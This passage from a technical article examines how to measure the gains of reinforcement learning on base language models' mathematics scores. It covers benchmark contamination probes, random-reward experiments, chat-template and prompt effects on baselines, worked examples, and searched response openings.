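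1. Cut each test problem after, say, 80% of its text.
2. Give the model the first part and let it continue, always picking the most probable next token.
3. Check whether the continuation reproduces the missing text word for word.
4. Check whether it goes on to give the correct answer to the original problem.

In one MATH-500 example, both models received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about perfect powers and $2^{24}$, and answered it correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question about divisors.

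Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the probe to more models. Given 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% of MATH-500 correctly and 0.0% of AIME-2025, a competition held after that model's release. A Llama model (printed as "Llama-3-1.8B", presumably Llama-3.1-8B) scored 2.8% and 0.0%. They took this as a sign that the older tests overlap with Qwen's training data and that Llama's training data has comparatively little such overlap.

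The Llama-3.1-8B figures are weaker evidence than they look. In the experiments by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, the model answered only 1.6% of MATH-500 correctly when it saw the complete problems, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison, with 43.6% correct on the complete problems, 24.8% with the first 80% of the text and 7.4% with the first 40%. Some problems evidently remain solvable, or guessable, without their last words. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2%, 63.8% and 41.2% under the same conditions. With 40% of the text, it kept 57% of its full accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 17%.

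AIME-2025 is also much harder than MATH-500, which could explain part of the drop to zero. AIME-2024 is a fairer comparison because Qwen2.5-Math-7B does about equally badly on both years when given whole problems. The table shows the model's scores, in per cent, from Wu, Zhang and colleagues. The last column is the share of problems whose missing text the model reproduced exactly when given only the first 60% of the problem.

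| Test | Whole problem | First 80% | First 60% | First 40% | Exact text from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 72.2 | 63.8 | 53.6 | 41.2 | 54.6 |
| AMC | 53.0 | 53.0 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 42.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

On AIME 2024, removing more than half of each question did not change the score. The score was only four problems out of 30, but the result is hard to explain without memorisation. The exact-text column also supports that explanation. The Llama base model is a usable control here because it was trained to continue text. It reproduced 3.8% of the MATH-500 endings when given the first 60% of each problem, and 17.8% when given the first 80%. Short endings are therefore often guessable, so the probe works better with shorter openings.

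Qwen models showed no general advantage at finishing sentences when Tu and colleagues tested them on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside mathematics. Given 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-32B reproduced 23.1% of the endings, the Llama model 19.9%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 12.5%. The control is imperfect because mathematics problems use more stock phrasing than trivia questions do.

The probe is much more informative when the model reproduces a problem's wording than when it fails to. A model that fails may still have read a paraphrase or translation of the problem, or a solution without the question. Tu and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe alongside newly released tests and text searches of the training data, where researchers can get that data.

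### Arithmetic that no one had written down

Wu, Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why, as other researchers had found, random or incorrect rewards can raise Qwen's scores on standard mathematics tests but do little for Llama. They considered two explanations. Qwen might have memorised the test answers, or it might be so good at mathematics that almost any training helps. They reasoned that if ability were the cause, such rewards should also raise Qwen's scores on problems it had never seen.

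The RandomCalculation test consists of arithmetic expressions generated by a program. The program takes whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and combines these at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The test has 1,000 expressions at each length from one to 20 steps. The training experiments used the five-step and ten-step sets, with 700 problems for training and 300 for validation.

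The answers often have many decimal places, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost always be zero. The researchers used partial credit instead. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 8586.00037, an answer of 8586 earns almost the full reward. An answer of 8596 loses all the credit for absolute error but almost none for relative error, and earns about 0.5.

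Only correct rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B steady improvement. Its average reward even rose above the best of 16 samples from the model before training. The other rewards went as follows:

- Random rewards, a coin flip for each response, made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement.
- Rewards for matching an incorrect answer that the model itself often gave were no better.
- Inverted rewards, which paid for wrong answers and not for right ones, quickly destroyed performance.

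Random and incorrect rewards sometimes gave small gains on five-step problems, which the paper attributes to learning the answer format. These gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only with correct rewards, but it never scored higher than the best of 16 samples it produced before training.

The paper concludes that contamination rather than mathematical ability explains the gains from useless rewards on MATH-500. As further evidence, it compares the wording of responses before and after training with random rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on ten-step arithmetic. But training with correct rewards also gave a far higher overlap on MATH-500 (0.56 against 0.19), so the difference may have more to do with the kind of problem than with memorization. The training experiment has a similar weakness, because RandomCalculation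 is not only uncontaminated but also made up of long decimal calculations that are very hard for Qwen.

### Useless rewards on a clean test

Wu, Wang and colleagues separated these two differences by looking for clean tests on which the models already did fairly well. They call the fit between a model and a task "model-task alignment" and measure it by pass@k before training. One test with a good fit was the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a collection of reasoning problems designed to depend little on prior knowledge. In the partial-prompt probe, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the ending of any Operation problem.

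They then trained both models with different rewards. For the logic tests, all training problems came from SynLogic, a set of generated puzzles. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | Fit | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Strong, probably contaminated | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Strong, clean | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
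| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | Strong, clean | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | Weak | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on Operation. They also helped Llama on Operation, although they hurt Llama on MATH-500. So contamination can't be necessary for the effect. The two papers are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because the ten-step arithmetic problems were uncontaminated but also a poor fit for Qwen, which had practically no chance of a perfect answer even with many attempts.

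Other surprising results also appeared on MATH-500 but not on SynLogic. Training Qwen2.5-7B on a single mathematics problem raised its MATH-500 score to between 58.7% and 65.2%, depending on the problem, not far below the 71.0% from the full training set. Training it on a single logic puzzle produced a SynLogic score of 2.4% or less, compared with 42.6% from the full set. Training only on penalties for wrong answers brought the model to 68.7% on MATH-500 but did not improve its SynLogic score.

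Good fit, measured by repeated sampling, looks a lot like latent ability, and the baseline scores support this interpretation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured 67.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B when they gave it only the question, compared with 40.8% in the table. The two studies used different token limits, so the comparison is rough, but most of the 30-point gain from correct rewards probably comes from the table's low baseline score. The model trained on random rewards scored 57.5%, which is lower than its base model scored with the better prompt.

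SynLogic is more promising for detecting learning. Rewarding format alone left Qwen at 1.5%, so badly formatted answers don't explain its low score, and only correct rewards produced a large gain. But Wu, Wang and colleagues tested the base model without worked examples, and a few solved puzzles in the prompt might have raised that score.

The classification by fit is imperfect. Before training, Qwen scored 45.2% on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks that the paper puts in the weak group, but only 27.2% on Operation, which it puts in the strong group. The ordinary score doesn't separate the groups, and pass@k also depends on the prompt. Researchers who want to use fit to predict the effect of training should measure it under good elicitation.

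### Which models and tests to use

A study should include at least two model families, since so many of the surprising results came from Qwen on mathematics. The second family should already have some success at the task. Testing Llama-3.1-8B, which solves 1.6% of complete MATH-500 problems, would mainly show that reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce when a model never succeeds. If one family starts from a base model and the other from an instruction-tuned model, the study should state this next to the scores, because the two gains are measured from different stages of training.

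At least one test should be newer than both the checkpoint and the problems used for reinforcement learning, because either set of training data can contain test answers. New competitions have few problems, so their scores are noisy. One problem on AIME 2025 is worth 3.3 points, and Tu and colleagues estimate that the random seed and decoding settings alone can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points. Combining several recent competitions reduces this noise. Generated problems are plentiful and free of leaked answers, but a gain on long arithmetic may not carry over to geometry.

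Where developers have published their mid-training data, as with Olmo, researchers can search it for the test problems and close variants, then identify the stage at which that kind of solution first appeared in training. For Qwen, whose training data isn't public, they must rely on probes and dates. Older tests such as MATH-500 can stay in the study for comparison with earlier work, but if the model can complete their problems when given only the first half, Tu and colleagues recommend labelling those scores as a measure of memorisation.

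## Choosing the prompt: chat template, instructions and worked examples

After choosing the checkpoint and test problems, a researcher has to decide what text to put around each problem. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so each part of the prompt affects its output. A prompt that works well for a trained assistant can work very badly for a base model.

### One question written four ways

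The table shows four common ways to give a base model the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" (the answer is 24).

| Prompt | What the model receives | Likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Only the question | A solution, or the next exercise in a list |
| Chat template | A system message, the question and the start of an assistant's turn, separated by special markers | An assistant's reply, if pretraining included such conversations; otherwise hard to predict |
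| Boxed-answer instruction | The question and a request to reason step by step and put the answer in a box | A typeset solution ending in a box, or further instructions, as on an exam paper |
| Worked examples | Several other questions with solutions, then this question | A solution with a similar layout and length, then another question |

A chat template makes a question look like part of a conversation by adding fixed markers and a system message, which is a general instruction placed before the conversation. Developers use these markers when they train a model to be an assistant, but a base model may have rarely seen them. Researchers often combine chat templates with other kinds of prompt. For example, many templates for mathematics also include an instruction to box the answer.

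### The same weights under different prompts

Liu and colleagues compared three zero-shot prompts. The first was the question alone. The second, the Qwen-Math template, puts the question inside Qwen's chat markers and adds a system message with instructions to reason step by step and box the answer. The third, the R1 template, comes from DeepSeek-R1 and is mostly ordinary prose describing a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering. It also specifies the tags for the thinking and the answer.

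The table gives scores in per cent for the Qwen2.5-Math base models, including results with four worked examples in the prompt. Each average covers five mathematics tests. The models always generated the most probable next token, up to 3,000 tokens per response.

| Prompt | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0 | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
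| Four worked examples | 0.0 | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-Math template | 20.0 | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Bare question | 16.7 | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

The bare question had the best average at both model sizes, beating the template written for Qwen's own mathematics models. The order of the other prompts depended on the test, so a prompt chosen on one test may be a poor choice for another. Worked examples beat the Qwen-Math template on MATH-500, but on AIME the smaller model solved six of the 30 problems with the template and none with the examples.

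The paper gives the 7B model's AIME 2024 score with the bare question as 0.2%, but the average of 38.2% requires a score of 20.0%. The misprint needs correcting before anyone uses the score as a baseline. The RL-trained 7B model scored 43.3% on this test, so using 0.2% would raise the calculated gain from about 23 points to 43.

Llama and DeepSeek base models attempted an answer more often with the R1 template, so the bare question isn't the best prompt for every family. The choice of prompt can change the measured gain. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the question alone, it scored 1.6% on MATH-500. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured 13.6% in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, with a simpler prompt than they used for the larger Qwen models. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 23.0%, a gain of 21.4 points from the first baseline and 9.4 from the second. Differences between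 the two evaluations other than the prompt may explain some of this gap.

Liu and colleagues chose a template for each model by counting how many responses attempted an answer. This needs no answer key, so it can't favour a prompt that scored well on the test by chance. But attempts can be wrong, so the prompt with the most attempts may not have the highest score.

Templates can also hurt in other settings. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that using a model's own chat template lowered accuracy for all six models tested, usually by a lot. An earlier study's code had applied the template to some of these models.

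### Training that repairs the damage

Liu and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of the three zero-shot prompts. With a suitable set of training questions, all three runs reached an average of about 40%. Their starting points were very different:

- With the R1 template, the model started at 7.9% and gained about 32 points.
- With the Qwen-Math template, it started at 24.2% and gained about 16.
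- With the bare question, it started at 33.1% and gained about 7.

These runs started from the same weights and finished at similar scores, so their gains differ mostly because their prompts produced different starting scores. Training with the R1 template gained 32 points, but deleting the template gains about 25 of those without any training. Liu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched template destroys an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds, and that researchers should be more cautious about claiming huge gains.

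With the Qwen-Math template, the best run trained only on grade-school problems from GSM8K, yet it nearly doubled the average score on much harder tests. The training more likely gave the model practice in producing solutions under that template than taught it competition mathematics.

With the R1 template, however, training on a narrow set of questions led to a lower final score. If the model already had the ability and the unfamiliar format only kept it from showing, training on almost any questions should have recovered it. Recovering from a bad template may therefore require real learning, and a low starting score can reduce the final score too.

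A second experiment in the paper may have the same problem. Liu and colleagues took Llama-3.2-3B, continued its pretraining on mathematical text, and then further trained one version on questions joined directly to their answers. That version scored 0.6% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning and 50.0% after.

It seems unlikely that two passes through a large collection of solved problems left the model almost unable to solve them. The reinforcement learning used the R1 template, which had also reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen was trained on similar question-answer text. If they scored the Llama baseline with this template, much of the 49-point gain could be due to the template lowering the baseline score. Testing the model before reinforcement learning with only the bare question would show how much. Their conclusion that mathematical pretraining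 raises the score after reinforcement learning doesn't depend on this baseline.

### A larger model with the same problem

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-32B. The base model scored 70.1% on MATH-500 with the bare question, but 46.8% and 41.7% with two chat templates. On AIME 2024, it scored 16.8% with the bare question and about 5% with either template.

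Both templates included a request for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, one after the question and the other in the system message. Because each template combined this request with chat markers, we can't tell from the experiment whether the request or the markers hurt performance.

The effect also depended on the subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the model scored 34.9% with the bare question and with one of the templates, and 32.3% with the other. A template that sharply lowers a mathematics baseline may have little or no effect on one in another subject.

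### What worked examples supply

Worked examples show a base model the format of an answer, roughly how long a solution should be, and where it ends. After finishing its solution, the model may continue the pattern by writing another question, so evaluators usually stop the response at that point. Examples can also show a method, which is closer to teaching the model than to eliciting what it can already do.

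Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tried to separate format from method. They gave models eight worked examples before each GSM8K problem, then replaced parts of those examples with "xxx":

1. With the example questions masked, accuracy fell somewhat.
2. With the questions and solutions masked, but the phrase introducing the final answer left in, accuracy fell further but stayed above the zero-shot score.
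3. With everything masked, accuracy returned to about the zero-shot level.

Even examples with no mathematics in them helped, because they made the models' answers easier for the scoring program to find. The program took the last number in the response, although the prompt had asked for a boxed answer. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the program, zero-shot prompting did at least as well as worked examples for most recent models. Examples still helped some weaker or older ones, including Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, and this help can't have come from answer format alone.

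All of these models had already been trained to follow instructions. Base models probably benefit more from examples, because their training doesn't reliably teach them to answer and then stop.

*LogicDiff* (2026) gives figures for LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. On GSM8K, LLaDA scored 22.0% zero-shot and roughly 70% to 78% with eight examples in the prompt. A version trained by reinforcement learning reached about 84.5%, a gain of over 60 points from the zero-shot baseline but only about 7 to 15 from the eight-shot one. On the harder MATH problems, examples raised the baseline only from 23.6% to about 27%, while the version trained by reinforcement learning scored about 41%. Several of these figures are approximate and the architecture is unusual, so the size of these differences may not carry over to ordinary base models.

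### Are worked examples fair to the other model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoided worked examples. They gave both the base model and the RL-trained model either the zero-shot prompt used in reinforcement learning or the benchmark's default prompt. They knew that developers commonly use examples to test base models, and that base models often gave unformatted or nonsensical responses without them. But they were concerned that examples might change how the base model reasons, making it harder to isolate the effect of training.

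This choice is reasonable for the main claim, that base models overtake RL-trained ones when both get many attempts. A poor prompt puts the base model at a disadvantage, so if it overtakes the RL-trained model anyway, a better prompt should only strengthen the result. But when each model gets one attempt, the same prompt makes the gain from reinforcement learning look larger, so it is a weak basis for measuring that gain.

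Researchers can easily address the objection that a few-shot baseline unfairly gives the base model help that the RL-trained model doesn't get. They can offer the same examples to both models and keep them only where they help. The objection is also a weak defence of a claim about better reasoning, because the examples take almost no effort to add and contain no answers to the test problems. If they bring the base model up to the RL-trained model's score, that test shows no reasoning advantage from reinforcement learning.

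The objection is stronger when the examples teach a method. Suppose the prompt for the question about 360 includes a solution for 72 that factors it into $2^3 \times 3^2$, adds one to each exponent and multiplies to get $4 \times 3 = 12$ divisors. A model could copy this procedure without having known it before. To check for this, researchers can replace the examples with ones from unrelated topics, such as geometry. If the base model's score stays about the same, the original examples were mostly supplying format.

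Nor is a few-shot baseline always a strong one. Four examples gave both Qwen2.5-Math models a lower average than the bare question did.

### The same prompt or each model's best

The scores in the next table are invented. Prompt A is the one used in reinforcement learning, and prompt B is the best prompt found for the base model.

| Model | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 52 |
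| RL-trained model | 68 | 60 |

If both models get the same prompt, the gain is 38 points with prompt A and 8 with prompt B. If each model gets its own best prompt, the gain is $68 - 52 = 16$ points.

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Switching to the RL-trained model gains 38 points for someone who has to use prompt A, perhaps because it is built into a product, and 8 points for someone who has to use prompt B. The 16-point gain measures how much reinforcement learning added beyond what prompt choice could achieve, so it is the number to use for a claim about improved reasoning.

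The own-best gain always falls between the other two. Let $p_b$ be the base model's best prompt and $p_r$ the RL-trained model's. Then

$$S(\text{RL},p_b)-S(\text{base},p_b)\;\le\;S(\text{RL},p_r)-S(\text{base},p_b)\;\le\;S(\text{RL},p_r)-S(\text{base},p_r).$$

The middle expression is the own-best gain. The left side replaces the RL-trained model's best prompt with another, which can't raise its score. The right side does the same to the base model, so the gain can't shrink. Since an RL-trained model usually does best with its training prompt, giving that prompt to both models tends to produce the largest of the three gains.

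Hu and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison with real models. The RL-trained model is SimpleRL-32B, which Zeng and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-32B. The gains are differences between the scores Hu and colleagues measured.

| Test | Base, bare question | Base, SimpleRL prompt | SimpleRL-32B, SimpleRL prompt | Gain, same prompt | Gain over bare question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 70.1 | 46.8 | 89.2 | 42.4 | 19.1 |
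| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 27.3 | 22.6 | 10.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 34.9 | 48.4 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

On MATH-500, more than half of the same-prompt gain disappears when the base model gets the bare question. On AIME 2025, only 1.9 points remain, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. The science gain doesn't change, so the mathematics scores aren't enough to conclude that the prompt explains everything.

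The last column only approximates the own-best gain. Hu and colleagues tried three prompts on the base model but ran SimpleRL-32B with its training prompt alone, so a better prompt for the trained model could increase the gain. They also compared the base model's prompts on the test problems themselves. Chance is unlikely to explain a 23-point difference on 500 problems, but it could determine which of two nearly equal prompts scores higher.

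RL-trained models may need less prompt search than base models. The research organisation Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, a model already trained to reason, on GPQA Diamond. The average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and with only 198 questions these differences weren't statistically significant. But this may not hold for every model, since the RL-trained Olmo-3-32B did far worse on MATH-500 without its training prompt.

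Epoch AI also warns that customising the set-up for each model can turn into optimising for the test. Fixing the list of prompts in advance and comparing them on separate problems limits this risk. For mathematics, the list should include at least the bare question, a plain question-and-answer layout, the training prompt and a few worked examples. Publishing the full grid of scores also lets readers with a different question calculate the gain they need.

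### An objection to scoring base models for correctness

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that tests of reasoning in base models wrongly treat the model's output as an attempt at the correct answer. Pretraining trains a model to predict likely text, which can be wrong. A good textbook, for example, may present an incorrect answer and then explain the mistake. If a base model continues a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explains why C is wrong, a program that checks only the letter will record a reasoning error that the model didn't make.

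They demonstrated the problem with simple, unfinished arguments. A valid one reads "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore", and the natural ending, "Sam made dinner", follows from the premises. They then changed the second sentence to "Sam made dinner", so that the matching ending, "Ann had lunch", no longer follows. They created 7,600 prompts of each kind and tested 13 base models with up to 32 billion parameters. Most of the models usually completed the pattern in both cases.

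When a base model gives a wrong answer, we can't tell whether it lacked the ability or wasn't attempting a correct answer. Chan and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound. They count models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model as post-trained, and consider them suitable for tests of ability. On their view, a reported gain is the difference between the trained model's score, which is easier to interpret, and the base model's score, which is hard to interpret.

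This is a good reason to distrust a low baseline, and to doubt that all of a gain comes from better reasoning. Chan and colleagues note that improved instruction-following and improved reasoning are hard to separate. But they accept that base-model scores can still help predict performance after further training, and that steering a base model towards following instructions may control for this confound. They are less optimistic about worked examples, because a model may copy superficial patterns from them.

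The argument is weaker when a base model succeeds. A claim about latent ability only concerns what the model can produce under a stated elicitation method, so it can hold even if correct answers are incidental to what pretraining optimised, as Chan and colleagues would say. A model can complete the argument about Ann and Sam by copying names and phrases from the prompt, but memorisation, not copying, might explain a score of 70% on competition problems whose answers don't appear there. Chan and colleagues also didn't ask the models for a valid conclusion, so their experiment doesn't show how much better the models would do with a prompt that made the task clear.

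The recommendation to focus on instruction-tuned models suits studies of how language models reason in general, but measuring what reinforcement learning added to a particular base model requires a score from before the training. For that measurement, the best approach is to elicit the base model's abilities better and report which prompts were tried.

### Signs of a bad prompt

A low score can come from a bad prompt or a weak model, and you can often tell which by reading 50 or so responses. The table lists common signs and the first thing to try for each.

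| What the responses contain | What to try |
|---|---|
| Reasoning but no final answer | A simpler request for the answer, or worked examples that end with one |
| A correct answer followed by invented questions | Stopping the response where the next question begins |
| Repetition or unrelated text up to the token limit | Removing the template, or using a simpler one |
| More exercises or instructions instead of a solution | A question-and-answer layout |
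| A wrong answer presented as an example of a mistake | Worked examples with correct solutions |

If a base model answers the original question correctly and then invents and answers another, an extractor that takes the last answer will pick the wrong one, and the model can lose credit for its correct answer. Chan and colleagues have seen base models follow their own answer with a new question asking whether that answer is true or false.

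Zeng and colleagues tracked the share of responses cut off at the length limit, which they call the clip ratio. They noticed that, early in training, base models often failed to end their responses, producing long or irrelevant text. They also found that complicated prompts could make training unstable for models that were poor at following instructions, and they gave simpler prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the smallest Qwen2.5 models.

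A high clip ratio can have causes other than the prompt. Some responses are cut off in the middle of sound reasoning because the length limit is too low. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B also had a high clip ratio during reinforcement learning, when it produced incoherent text in several languages. Reading the responses usually reveals the cause.

When a base model often fails to give a final answer, rerunning it with a better prompt, or with the first few words of the response already supplied, is better than adjusting its score. Suppose a model scores 36%, and only 60% of its responses contain a final answer. Counting only those responses would raise its score to 60%, but that isn't a fair baseline, since the model may have failed to finish mainly on the harder problems. Rerunning it avoids having to guess how it would have done on them.

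## Getting more from the base model without training it

Supplying the first few words of a response can rescue answers that would otherwise never finish, and for some base models it raises accuracy about as much as reinforcement learning does. Researchers have also raised scores by changing how the model samples, using a program to search for a better prompt, and placing the model in a scaffold. None of these methods changes the weights, so they all belong in the search for a strong baseline, though some need far more compute than others.

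### Finding a two-token opening

The openings that Wang and colleagues gave to Olmo-3-7B came from an automatic search:

1. A beam search, which extends many partial texts at once and keeps the most probable, proposed openings of up to two tokens. The researchers ran it on 30 problems from the MATH training set and kept the 20 openings with the highest average probability.
2. The model wrote 16 continuations of each opening for each problem.
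3. The researchers measured how far the 16 final answers agreed. If answer $a$ makes up a share $\hat p(a)$ of them, the entropy is $H = -\sum_a \hat p(a)\log_2 \hat p(a)$. It is 0 when all 16 agree, 1 when they split evenly between two answers, and 4 when they all differ. Missing answers counted together as one more answer.
4. They chose the opening with the lowest average entropy and supplied it at the start of every test response.

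The search doesn't use the correct answers. It assumes that samples are more likely to be right when they agree, but *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that repeated samples may settle on the same wrong answer. The search worked well for Olmo-3-7B. The chosen opening (a full stop, a blank line and "Okay") cut the average entropy from 1.46 to 0.44. When the researchers tried 500 openings on MATH-500, the best one scored only 1.1 points higher than the chosen one.

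This opening raised Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above that of its RL-trained counterpart. For Qwen3-14B, the search selected "Alright,". The table gives that model's accuracy in per cent. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. Wang and colleagues trained the model in the last column themselves.

| Test | Base | Base, with "Alright," | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
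| MATH-500 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 23 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| HumanEval | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

The opening matches reinforcement learning on every mathematics test but doesn't help with programming. The search used only mathematics problems, so a search on programming problems might have found a better opening. Olmo's opening did carry over to programming, raising its HumanEval score from 50.2% to 69.8%.

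Openings barely help some models. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at or below 2% on MATH-500 with every opening tried under the "Answer:" prompt. Four worked examples raised its score to 18.7%, and adding an opening to those examples lowered it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes solutions unprompted, gained only two or three points from openings.

Openings can also raise a few-shot baseline considerably. With four worked examples, Qwen3-14B scored 52.3% on MATH-500, and adding the opening "Alright," raised this to 83.0%. A study that used only worked examples would have set the baseline about 30 points too low.

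### How much of the training gain is in the opening

Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. The probability rose from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo's opening and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen3-14B's. Wang and colleagues tested whether this matters by having one Olmo model start each response and the other finish it. In this test, nearly all of the gain on MATH-500 came from how the response began. Accuracy was 77.7% when the RL-trained model wrote the opening and the base model continued, but fell to 43.7% when the roles were reversed, about the same as the base model alone.

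They also supplied the opening in every training response during reinforcement learning. Before the first update, Olmo-3-7B performed as well as it did after about 100 steps of ordinary training, and Qwen3-14B performed as well as it did after about 50. Training with the opening then added little, while ordinary training caught up.

Olmo's average response length rose from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, so Wang and colleagues checked whether length explained the improvement. They cut the stored responses at a range of lengths and scored them again. At cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more, responses with the opening were more accurate than those without it, and they reached the RL-trained model's accuracy at roughly half the length. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long as "Okay" did but scored lower than using no opening.

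"Okay" seems to matter only because of the training data. In Olmo's mid-training data, it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and repeated the mid-training. When responses had to begin with "Chicken", a model trained on the original text scored 2.4% on MATH-500. The model trained on the edited text scored 37.2% with "Chicken" and 38.3% with "Okay". "Okay" probably still worked after the edit because it already helped a little before mid-training. The researchers then also replaced the "Question:" labels in short question-answer documents with "Okay," and accuracy with "Okay" fell to 0.2%.

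So the text that best elicits a base model's abilities may be something no person would think to write. Because the edits changed only the mid-training data, they also link much of the cue's effect to mid-training.

### A smaller effect on competition problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested several explanations of the gain on one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using the 120 problems from AIME 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. The researchers then changed how the base model generated its responses and measured how much of the 9.32-point gain these changes recovered. Each row of the table is based on 16 samples per problem, and the values are in per cent.

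| Change to the base model's responses | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| Begin with "Alright, I" | 11.61 | 35.00 |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.48 | 20.83 |
| Insert "Re" (as in "Re-examine") by a fixed rule | 4.32 | 10.83 |
| Insert both by fixed rules | 2.29 | 8.33 |
| Make "Re" more probable | 8.5 | 24.17 |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.74 | 36.67 |
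| RL-trained model's top token wherever the two models disagree | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| RL-trained model, for comparison | 19.32 | 40.00 |

"Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, or about 62 more correct responses out of 1,920. This is somewhat more than the variation between repeated runs of the base model, whose pass@1 ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

The RL-trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, perhaps because it had learned to pause and check. The base model did much worse when a rule inserted "Wait" each time it began a new section heading just after a formula. The rule applied whether or not anything needed checking, and the paper suggests that this interrupted sound reasoning. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the five most probable next tokens. All 282 responses that received six or more insertions were wrong.

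The most successful change used some tokens from the RL-trained model. At each step, the program compared the two models' most probable next tokens given the text so far. If they differed, it used the RL-trained model's token, and otherwise the base model sampled as usual. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RL-trained model, yet this recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval: 77.0% to 108.6%). The later tokens from the RL-trained model added 5.2 points over "Alright" alone.

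This result can't serve as a baseline, because the method uses the RL-trained model at every step. A borrowed token may be a correction that the base model wouldn't have made, and 4% of a 6,000-token response is about 250 borrowed tokens. The row with the base model's own top tokens has a weaker form of the same problem, since the program still needs the RL-trained model to find where the two models disagree. Of the changes in the table that improved the score, only the fixed openings count as elicitation of the base model.

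### Why the two papers disagree

Both papers tested Qwen3-4B, and their scores on MATH-500 explain much of the disagreement.

| Paper | Base | Base, with searched opening | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 54.9 | 71.5 | 75.4 |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 71.1 | not tested | 84.4 |

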